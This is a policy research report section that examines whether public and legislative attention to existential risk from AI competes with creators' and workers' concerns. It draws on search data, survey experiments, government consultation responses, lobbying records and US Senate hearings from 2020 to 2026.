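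The only result on copyright comes from Google search data. Grunewald used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 0.44. Searches about AI ethics fell by 0.1, and those for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. For most of the other people and topics, Grunewald could not distinguish the effect from zero.

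Searches about copyright were nevertheless 1.3 standard deviations higher after extinction risk made the news than in the months between ChatGPT's release and that point. Both results can be right, because growing interest in AI could have increased copyright searches faster than attention to existential risk reduced them. Grunewald called the model weak evidence, since other events could affect both kinds of search. People also look up copyright for reasons unrelated to AI.

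The copyright result may even be evidence for the effect this report examines, that copyright disputes draw attention away from existential risk. Grunewald's model assumes that interest in existential risk affects interest in copyright and not the reverse, but a big copyright lawsuit that drew readers away from stories about extinction could produce much the same numbers.

### Three experiments with headlines

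The best test of distraction among individuals is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people from the survey panel Prolific. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

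Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group on the existential risks of AI, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, the main question was whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. They used all three measures in the third study.

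The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings, compared with reading nothing. The adjusted P value corrects for the many hypotheses tested, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
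| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is little sign that they made them care less about present harms. The only such sign is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study found a small rise. Its figures imply a 95 per cent interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. People in every group thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, but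 expected both to have about the same impact if they happened.

Participants read short texts, answered soon afterwards and could give every risk a high score. Hoes cautiously concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments could also help show whether attention to present harms displaces fear of catastrophe. One group read only about immediate harms and also rated existential risks, so its ratings could be compared with those of the group that read nothing. The article does not estimate this effect, because its hypothesis concerned displacement in the other direction, but the data are public. Such a comparison would still cover only immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, not unlicensed training on books or songs.

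Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, said after the article appeared that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also said that advocates of AI safety and AI ethics had benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they were mostly unwilling to cooperate. This is an informed judgement about coalitions, which the experiments did not study. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still treat the question as contested, because the effects on funding, regulators' attention and institutional agendas could differ from those on individual opinion.

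### Worry and attention

The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists test whether a sudden new fear reduces an old one. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked people's worries and attention in the United States, Italy and China, along with news and Twitter coverage. As COVID-19 drew more attention and caused more worry, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, likewise found little loss of concern about climate change among 1,858 British residents surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020.

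So Hoes and Gilardi could be right about worry even if one AI issue takes news coverage or committee time from another. Legislative attention is more like the attention Sisco and colleagues measured than like worry. But the comparison is imperfect, because a pandemic and climate change are largely separate stories, while the two agendas here both concern AI.

Catastrophe was never a large part of AI news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which analysed coverage in 27 countries, found that societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risk came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risk. The critics' fear that extinction would push everything else out of the news therefore looks exaggerated, at least for the world's press as a whole.

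### Who leads Congress?

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) came closer to measuring legislators' attention. It covers 2017 to 2019 and uses about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff used keywords to identify three ways of presenting AI: as a source of innovation, as an ethical and social problem, or as a contest between countries. One message could fit several.

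Two groups may post more about AI in the same month because interest is growing everywhere. Schiff therefore used ARIMA models, which account for a series' own trend and recent fluctuations, and then tested whether weeks with more public messages also had more messages from Congress. Schiff also used vector autoregression, which put the public, Congress and the newspaper into one model and predicted each week's values from those of the previous two weeks.

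A rise of one standard deviation in public messages was associated with about 1.5 more messages from Congress that week, or 22.4 per cent above the average. The effect of Congress's messages on the public's was only 2.4 per cent. Public messages about innovation had nearly the same effect on Congress, at 20.2 per cent. The estimate for ethics was 13.1 per cent and not statistically significant. The second method showed a similar pattern, and in it the public accounted for about 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

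Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress's attention to AI in general, but has no special influence over its attention to AI ethics. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Members of Congress posted only 413 messages about ethics in three years, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, and 13 per cent is not clearly different from 20. Schiff also warned that the results do not prove causation, since outside events could have prompted both groups to post.

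Ethics grew anyway, from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half, while its share of the public's messages stayed below a tenth. Members were probably responding to something other than hashtag users. Campaign groups and experts are obvious candidates, though Schiff measured neither. If they were responsible, union lobbyists may influence a senator more than large numbers of angry posts from illustrators.

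An experiment on state legislators also suggests that direct contact matters. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, researchers and an AI think tank emailed a story about AI to some state legislative offices and expert information to others, contacting more than 7,300 in all. Stories worked about as well as expert information. Both parties engaged as much with messages about ethical harm as with messages about economic competitiveness, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Neither study can show whether creators' stories displace attention to frontier risk. Schiff put safety in the same category as bias and inequality, and the Twitter data end almost three years before ChatGPT.

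### Which messages make people act?

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages on AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

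Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among 18-to-24-year-olds. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Warnings about catastrophic harm may therefore be more persuasive when they focus on weapons than when they focus on human extinction.

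These rankings don't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because people can be more worried about one thing without forgetting another. Trippenbach and colleagues also recorded what people said would move them, not what they did. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The six themes did not include copyright, so the results are more encouraging for unions than for record labels.

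Polls from 2026 show a similar gap between what people believe and what they prioritise. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 84 per cent of likely voters agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. The institute campaigns for rules to address this risk, and respondents can agree with a poll statement without having to choose between priorities.

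Warnings of catastrophe can still persuade people in some settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard discussion of a book on extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. But the respondents had chosen to attend, and nearly all of them already thought the risk should be a global priority.

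Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) is probably a better guide to ordinary voters, though it relied on focus groups. In the first round, participants saw future dangers as speculation. The researchers then replaced references to Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with a simple account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants found this much more persuasive, and many were horrified. Warnings about extinction may have done badly in 2025 partly because campaigners had no such event to cite.

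Frontier-risk campaigners therefore have their own reasons to talk about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, recommend doing so. They want campaigners to use public anger over harms such as suicides linked to chatbots to win rules on testing before release, independent audits and developers' liability, which would also apply to catastrophic risks. They admit that legislators might pass only age restrictions.

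This makes it harder to tell who is responsible for reframing. If "AI risk" comes to mean lost jobs or harm to children, unions and creators may have changed its meaning, or safety groups may have done so deliberately. The content of the resulting bills is a better guide than the speeches to whether the frontier-risk agenda has advanced. A bill on children's chatbots that only requires age checks would not advance it, but one that makes developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities would, even if nobody mentioned extinction while debating it.

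## Consultation responses and lobbying registers: who turned up, and for what

Polls and experiments measure what individuals think about AI, while government records list the organisations that wrote to governments about it, met ministers or paid lobbyists. These records show fairly clearly who wanted what. They are weaker evidence on whether one campaign crowds out another, because a department can accept any number of letters.

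### Britain, 2020 to 2023

The Intellectual Property Office, which handles British copyright policy, was asking about AI well before ChatGPT. It first sought views in autumn 2020 and received 92 responses, according to Bond's *Call for Views on AI and IP*. A formal consultation ran from 29 October 2021 to 7 January 2022 (UK government, *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, 2021). It covered copyright in works that a computer makes without a human author, licensing or exceptions for text and data mining, and patents for inventions devised by AI.

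The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence and IP* reports 88 written submissions from the creative, technology and pharmaceutical industries, charities, academics and lawyers. Potter Clarkson's *Patents and AI* adds that more than 60 people took part in roundtables. Wolters Kluwer's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* describes how rights holders opposed a wider exception for data mining, while users of data wanted one. Some researchers complained that licence fees had priced them out. Officials had asked for figures on licensing, but nobody supplied any. Despite rights holders' objections, ministers chose an exception that covered any purpose and allowed no opt-out, though they later withdrew it.

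The next British consultation, which ran from 29 March to 21 June 2023, was much broader and covered a white paper proposing general principles for regulating AI. The UK government's *AI regulation* (2023) lists seven topics, which include foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), legal responsibility for harm, and new central functions such as assessing risk, but not copyright.

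The UK government received 409 written responses, or 359 after officials removed duplicates, blanks and spam. Its *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* lists 31 of the 359 under arts and entertainment (about 9 per cent) and 75 under AI, digital and technology (about 21 per cent). Several creative-sector replies were identical or nearly identical, and dealt largely with copyright. The breakdown by type of organisation is less useful here because it groups trade unions with businesses and trade associations.

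Only "a few" respondents raised existential risk, although the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction while this consultation was open. "A few" probably means less than a tenth, because the government used "some" for between a tenth and a fifth of respondents and "a few" for a smaller number. "A few" also supported moratoriums, bans or limits on foundation models. By contrast, around a fifth of those who answered the questions on foundation models were worried about the data used to build them, including its quality and whether developers had obtained it lawfully and ethically.

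Intellectual property came up in the official summaries of several questions, including those on transparency and redress. Over half of respondents thought the existing routes to redress were inadequate, and one complaint was that rights holders could not enforce their rights without knowing what was in the training data. Creators therefore brought their concern into a consultation about something else, but they did not reframe AI risk, because neither the government's questions nor its reply defined it as a risk to creators.

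The government's reply, published in February 2024, moved towards the frontier-risk agenda. The government was considering binding obligations for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. The options included licences for models and permits before a model goes on the market. It also planned to keep studying when such rules should apply, perhaps using both computing power and capability tests, although half of respondents had called computing power an inadequate guide. This shift owed more to the Bletchley summit and the new AI Safety Institute than to the number of responses.

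Officials also met 364 people in person, 278 of them at 19 roundtables. One event for academics and think tanks was about AI safety, and education, transport, finance, law and health had their own sessions. The creative industries are not on that list, although their representatives attended some of the roundtables. Creators were therefore more visible in the written replies in 2023, while the government's own programme of meetings included AI safety.

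### The 11,520 replies on copyright

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opened a ten-week consultation on 17 December 2024. It drew 11,520 responses, about 130 times as many as the 2021 consultation. Ministers offered four options and said they preferred an exception with an opt-out.

The UK government has published two sets of results. Its progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), counted only people who used the online form. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) also tried to record the preferences of the 1,410 who replied by email.

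| Option | Online replies only (December 2025) | Online and email (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Broad exception, no opt-out | 0.5% | "Very low" |
| 3. Exception with opt-out (ministers' preference) | 3% | 3% |
| No preference stated | 1.5% | Not given |

The often-quoted 88 per cent is therefore accurate for the online form, but 81 per cent is the better figure for the whole consultation.

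More than 3,000 of the replies followed template letters or survey answers that campaigners had circulated. One template argued that an opt-out would hurt small creators most, because they are the least likely to reserve their rights. The government counted each template reply separately. If there were exactly 3,000 of them and all chose licensing, about 6,330 of the other 8,520 replies, or 74 per cent, still favoured it. The templates made the response look larger and somewhat more united, but they didn't create the majority.

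Counting replies can also understate support, because a reply from UK Music or the Publishers Association counts the same as one illustrator's, although each body represents a large part of its industry. The total is better evidence of the creative sector's ability to mobilise people than of British public opinion. The government attributed the result partly to the large number of creators who responded, since most technology companies favoured one of the two exceptions.

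The options also affected the result, and the 81 per cent support for option 1 overstates the demand for stricter copyright law. Ministers described option 1 as strengthening copyright, but British law already requires a licence for most commercial training. Many people who chose it were content with that law and mainly wanted developers to disclose what they had copied, so that owners could enforce their rights. Few asked for tighter limits on existing exceptions.

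Some developers also opposed the opt-out, because they expected so many owners to use it that the exception would be nearly worthless. They wanted a broad exception instead. OpenAI warned that it would have to check for newly reserved works before each training run. Google accepted a modified opt-out, together with a separate exception for research. Counting only rights holders would therefore leave out some critics of ministers' preferred option.

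On the other questions, most respondents wanted developers to disclose their sources, and respondents from most sectors accepted labelling of AI output in principle. Some supported better protection of voices and faces, but respondents did not agree on whom it should cover or what form it should take. None of the consultation's main subjects concerned catastrophic harm, so a frontier-risk group would have had to raise the subject itself. It could have argued, as the Creative Rights in AI Coalition later did, that disclosing training data would help safety testing.

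### American requests for comment

Two American inquiries in 2023 show a similar gap. In April, the NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, asked how audits, assessments and certifications could show that AI systems are trustworthy. In August, the Copyright Office asked about copyright and AI.

The NTIA received more than 1,440 separate comments. By its count, about 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Industry made up about 48 per cent of this second group, non-profit advocates 37 per cent and research bodies 15 per cent. The NTIA's categories don't show how many of the advocates were concerned about catastrophic harm and how many about discrimination, privacy or jobs.

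The U.S. Copyright Office opened its inquiry with *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), a notice dated 30 August. The office asked technical questions about how developers collect and use works, legal questions about fair use, and factual questions about licensing (Library Learning Space, 2025, reposting the introduction to one of the office's later reports). It also asked who should own AI output and who should be liable when it infringes copyright.

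Rights holders and technology companies both responded to the U.S. Copyright Office's consultation on AI and copyright. The Copyright Alliance (2023), a non-profit that campaigns for copyright owners, and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, filed comments. Chamber of Progress' *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023) reported more than 9,000 comments when the first round ended on 30 October. The total passed 10,000 after a second round for replies, according to the Office's *Artificial Intelligence Study*.

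Cornerstone Research's *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments on AI* (2025) gives the exact number as 10,371, about seven times the NTIA's total. The consultancy used AI to sort the comments by sentiment. The British government had promised that people would read every reply to its consultation without AI, and assigned about 80 officials to the job. With either method, sentiment is a poor substitute for a policy preference, because a novelist may be furious with OpenAI and still think that existing law is good enough.

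The sevenfold difference in responses between the copyright and accountability consultations is better evidence of organisation than of how much Americans cared about each issue. An illustrator can answer a question about the use of illustrations from experience, and professional bodies can tell their members how to reply, but few people have any experience of auditing an AI system. As Olson's theory predicts, groups whose members had a direct interest could produce a large response quickly.

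The best American test of overlap came in 2025, when the White House asked what should go into its AI Action Plan. The suggested topics included intellectual property, the workforce, national security, technical and safety standards, and AI risks in general, so campaigners on both agendas had reason to reply. The request closed on 15 March and drew 10,068 comments.

Creative-sector and frontier-risk campaigners both responded to the White House consultation on AI. More than 400 film, television and music professionals signed a letter urging the White House not to weaken copyright for AI companies, while OpenAI asked the government to protect developers' ability to learn from copyrighted material. The Future of Life Institute called for mandatory off-switches on powerful systems and measures to deal with job losses. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test models for national security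 risks. The letter's signatories and the institute asked for different things, and neither had to give way for the other to be heard.

Anyone analysing so many texts has to choose categories, and that choice can leave an agenda out of the results. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policy documents on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. The paper mentions intellectual property as a possible policy goal, but the tool does not score it. The tool could help show how far a set of proposals emphasises safety, but not whether copyright had replaced safety as the main concern.

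### The EU's 2020 consultation and the AI Act

The European Commission consulted on its AI white paper from February to June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. It received 1,215 contributions. By its count, 406 came from citizens, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society, 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. The civil society group included 22 trade unions, less than 2 per cent of all respondents, although some of them represent millions of workers.

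Many respondents also attached position papers. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared these papers with the AI Act that the EU adopted four years later. Lake excluded papers that were too short or not in English, which reduced the sample from 440 to 326. One of the excluded papers was apparently from the Austrian trade union federation, so labour's representation fell further.

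Lake wrote rules that searched each sentence for words such as "fundamental rights", "certification" or "innovation", and gave more weight to explicit demands than to descriptions. The results showed how much each organisation emphasised each theme. A clustering program then sorted organisations with similar profiles into six groups. Lake calls these groups coalitions, following Sabatier's framework, but stresses that their members need not have worked together.

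The largest group focused on technical governance, such as standards, certification and risk assessment. The others emphasised rights, industry's compliance costs, innovation, medical safety, or a mixture of themes. Companies and business associations made up about 70 per cent of the industry group. The rights group was more mixed, with NGOs making up only 43.5 per cent and businesses and universities among the rest.

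To compare a group with the white paper and then with the Act, Lake used cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b list the weight that two texts give to each theme. The result is 1 if both texts divide their emphasis in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no themes. Lake reports that similarity fell least for the technical governance group between the white paper and the Act, more for the rights group, and most for the innovation and industry groups.

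Lake's explanation is that a law has to specify who must do what and who will check. A demand for audits fits that form much better than a call for ethical AI or European competitiveness. If this is right, frontier-risk demands like "developers must test their models and report the results" and creative-sector demands like "publish a list of your training data" could survive drafting where "prevent extinction" and "respect human creativity" could not. A campaign might then fail because of how it worded its demands, even if no rival campaign was competing for legislators' attention.

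The evidence for this explanation is thin. The Act is a law, so it would contain more about enforcement than a white paper whoever had lobbied. Lake did not interview negotiators or follow the drafts, and says that similarity does not prove influence. The thesis is also inconsistent. Lake reports that the rules matched about 9 per cent of sentences on average, but in an appendix about half of the sentences in a typical paper match. The text treats a fall in similarity as a loss, but according to the caption of the relevant chart, a negative change means closer agreement with the Act. The direction of the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

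The thesis also cannot be used to compare the two agendas. Its appendix lists creative industries as a theme, which the rules detect through words such as "music" and "media" and give a low weight. The appendix has no theme for catastrophic harm or loss of control, only a general one for risk, safety and security.

### Did the two sides answer the same consultations?

| Consultation | Written replies | What officials asked about |
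|---|---|---|
| EU, February to June 2020 | 1,215 | General rules for AI |
| UK, October 2021 to January 2022 | 88 | Copyright and patents |
| UK, March to June 2023 | 409 (359 after cleaning) | General rules for AI, including foundation models |
| US Commerce Department, April to June 2023 | More than 1,440 | Audits and other checks on AI systems |
| US Copyright Office, August to December 2023 | 10,371 | Copyright |
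| UK, December 2024 to February 2025 | 11,520 | Copyright, labelling and digital replicas |
| US White House, February to March 2025 | 10,068 | Any priority for AI policy |

The British government published the names of most people and organisations that replied online to its 2023 AI white paper. Of the 207 names, at least 20 are recognisably those of rights holders' bodies, creative companies or creative unions. They include the record labels' trade body BPI, the Publishers Association, PRS for Music, Getty Images, the Society of Authors, the performers' union Equity and the National Union of Journalists.

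Frontier-risk groups are harder to find on the list. The clearest examples are Labour for the Long Term, a group concerned with long-term policy; Aligned AI, a company working to make AI systems follow human intentions; and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which also studies many other aspects of AI. A few individuals on the list work on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear.

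Groups missing from the list may still have taken part, because it leaves out all 150 respondents who replied by email, and large organisations often prefer to send a letter. The list can show that both sides answered the consultation, but not how many replies each sent. It contains no joint reply from creators and safety groups, which would have been a sign of support.

Frontier-risk groups are less visible in the copyright consultations. When the UK government discussed the status quo, compulsory licensing and the opt-out in March 2026, it cited rights holders, AI developers, technology trade bodies, libraries, lawyers and academics, but no organisation that campaigns mainly against catastrophic harm. Some could be among the thousands of respondents it did not name.

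Rights holders therefore seem to have used the general debate about AI rules to raise copyright, while frontier-risk groups mostly stayed out of the copyright debate. This is probably because a general AI law could include a copyright clause, but a copyright law was unlikely to include a safety-testing requirement. Rights holders also had the advantage of being able to make their case in both debates.

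Both sides wanted developers to disclose more about their models. In 2023, many respondents to the British white paper wanted developers to report what went into their models, including training data and computing power. Rights holders need the information about training data, and frontier-risk advocates often want the information about computing power. A single disclosure law could be drafted to require both.

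### What lobbying registers add

American lobbyists have to file quarterly reports that name their client, the subjects they worked on and the parts of government they contacted. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles the reports, counted 158 organisations lobbying on AI in 2022, more than 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024.

AI developers' spending on federal lobbying rose quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's total went from $280,000 to $720,000. Frontier-risk groups started lobbying at about the same time. Politico reported in February 2024 that two non-profits, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy, had begun to lobby Congress directly. Unions, record labels and film studios had already employed lobbyists in Washington for decades.

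These figures cannot show how much anyone spent on each agenda, because each report gives only one total for the quarter. OpenAI's total might cover copyright, export controls and safety testing, and a film studio's might combine AI with piracy and tax. The official subject codes include one for copyright, patents and trademarks but none for AI, so researchers have to search lobbyists' short descriptions for the term. A search for "artificial intelligence" may miss a studio that writes "digital replicas".

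The reports also omit much of this activity. Federal law does not count replies to a published request for comments or testimony at a hearing as lobbying contacts, so the 10,371 comments on copyright do not appear as lobbying. Lobbyists do not have to name the officials they met, and the disclosure system largely excludes grassroots campaigns, advertising and research. A union that persuades thousands of members to write to Congress may therefore look less active than a company that hires one lobbying firm.

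The British register is narrower still. It covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for a paying client, but not people who lobby for their own employer, so it excludes most of the work of Google's policy staff, the TUC or the Publishers Association. Researchers rely more on the lists of ministers' meetings that departments publish, which name the organisation and give the subject in a few words. These lists do not record what anyone said, and they mostly leave out meetings with junior officials and political advisers.

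On 24 May 2023, almost a month before the white paper consultation closed, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The meeting probably did more to put frontier risk on the government's agenda than the few consultation respondents who wrote about it, although Sunak may have invited the executives because he was already interested in the subject.

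By 2025 the creative sector had regular access too. According to the UK government, the technology and culture secretaries held copyright roundtables with representatives of the creative, media and AI sectors, two in July and one in September. Four expert groups with more than 50 members met in November and early December, and ministers also arranged meetings with interested MPs and peers. The Data (Use and Access) Act required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026.

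Crowding out is most plausible in this part of the record. The technology secretary, who is also responsible for policy on frontier AI, has limited time, and Parliament had set a deadline for the copyright work. But the 80 or so officials who read the replies already worked on intellectual property, so they would probably not have been drafting safety rules instead. To show crowding out, researchers would need evidence that ministers or their AI staff postponed something for lack of time, which a list of copyright meetings cannot provide.

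Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, examined the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials declared in 2023. Of 97 meetings, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Business had far more access than its critics, but the figures are less useful for comparing the two agendas, because "industry" can include both a record label that wants licences and a developer that wants to avoid them. The count also excluded lobbyists' meetings with member governments, which had to approve the AI Act.

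### Who pays for frontier-risk advocacy

Olson's theory suggests that a campaign to prevent catastrophe would depend on a few wealthy donors, and the largest gifts fit this prediction. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $660 million. Unions and trade bodies can rely on members' fees. The institute did not need such fees, but it also had fewer people who could write to their representatives.

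Philanthropists also paid for expertise inside government. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and their pay did not count as lobbying. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022, more than ten times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying in 2023.

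Critics told Politico that Horizon's fellowship programme could draw Congress's attention from present harms to speculative risks. Horizon denied that it was promoting an agenda. The critics' concern is reasonable, because a fellow may brief a member, suggest witnesses or help draft a bill. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists subsidise legislators' offices by supplying information and labour. Fellows give similar help to offices that may have little technical expertise. But a fellow also answers to the member of Congress, who can ignore the advice, and many of the fellows' tasks had nothing to do with extinction.

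In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Comparing offices with and without fellows would not isolate the effect of this money on attention to frontier risk, because members who already worried about powerful AI would have been more likely to ask for a fellow.

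## Hearings in the US Congress

Consultation replies and lobbying reports show what organisations wanted from legislators. Hearing transcripts also show what legislators asked, including whether they pursued a warning about catastrophe or moved on to songs, newspapers and jobs. The best-known series of AI hearings began on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. By September 2024 the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had held six "Oversight of AI" hearings.

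### Six hearings and 21 witnesses

| Date | Title | Main subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for Artificial Intelligence | General rules | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| 25 July 2023 | Principles for Regulation | Frontier risk | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
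| 12 September 2023 | Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | General rules | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| 10 January 2024 | The Future of Journalism | Journalism and copyright | Two media trade bodies, the publisher Condé Nast, a journalism professor |
| 16 April 2024 | Election Deepfakes | Elections | New Hampshire's secretary of state, the heads of three AI companies |
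| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' Perspectives | Frontier risk and safety inside AI companies | Helen Toner (Georgetown), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), David Evan Harris (Berkeley) |

Two of the six hearings were mainly about frontier risk, and one was mainly about journalism and copyright. The subcommittee returned to frontier risk eight months after the journalism hearing, so copyright did not permanently replace it. Six hearings are too few to show whether the subcommittee would have held a third hearing on frontier risk if it had not held the one on journalism and copyright.

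Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked passages, most of them about three lines long, and grouped them into themes. Three beliefs came up often among industry witnesses, and senators repeated them:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Russell put its potential value at $14 quadrillion or more, and several witnesses and senators mentioned curing cancer or slowing climate change.
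- AI's development is inevitable, so nobody can stop it and legislators can only adapt.
- American companies protect American values by staying ahead of China. Leach calls this belief AI nationalism.

Leach argues that these beliefs helped companies resist strict rules and made present harms, such as discrimination and energy use, seem worth accepting. Senators also tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. Altman said in May that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but by July Blumenthal was listing cures for cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

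The study is openly critical of the industry. Leach started from the view that AI models copy rather than learn, and looked for beliefs that served the companies' interests, and so was likely to find them. Leach did not count how often each theme occurred, so the study can't show whether copyright or catastrophe received more time.

Some of the evidence that senators took their ideas from the industry is also weak. Leach quotes Nvidia's Dally saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor", but Booker used it in May, four months before Dally testified. Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider rules to slow AI or limit its developers' power. Both rejected a general pause, but Altman proposed an agency that could take away a developer's licence, and Blumenthal supported licensing and outside testing.

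Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and in one place counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the study's appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eleven have a current technology-industry label, two have a former one, and three came from the media. The eleven include Marcus and Bengio, whom Leach also labels as academics, and Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher. Only eight witnesses are labelled solely as industry. Technology companies were therefore the largest group, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong, and some of the people Leach counts as industry criticised it.

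None of the 21 represented a union, and none was an artist or performer. Blumenthal did enter a letter from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union into the May record, along with a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute. Record labels and performers could go to another subcommittee, but workers outside the creative industries had no obvious equivalent within the Judiciary Committee.

### From extinction to jobs in one question

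The official transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's May 2023 hearing, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains a small but clear case of a warning about human extinction being reframed as a concern about jobs. Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

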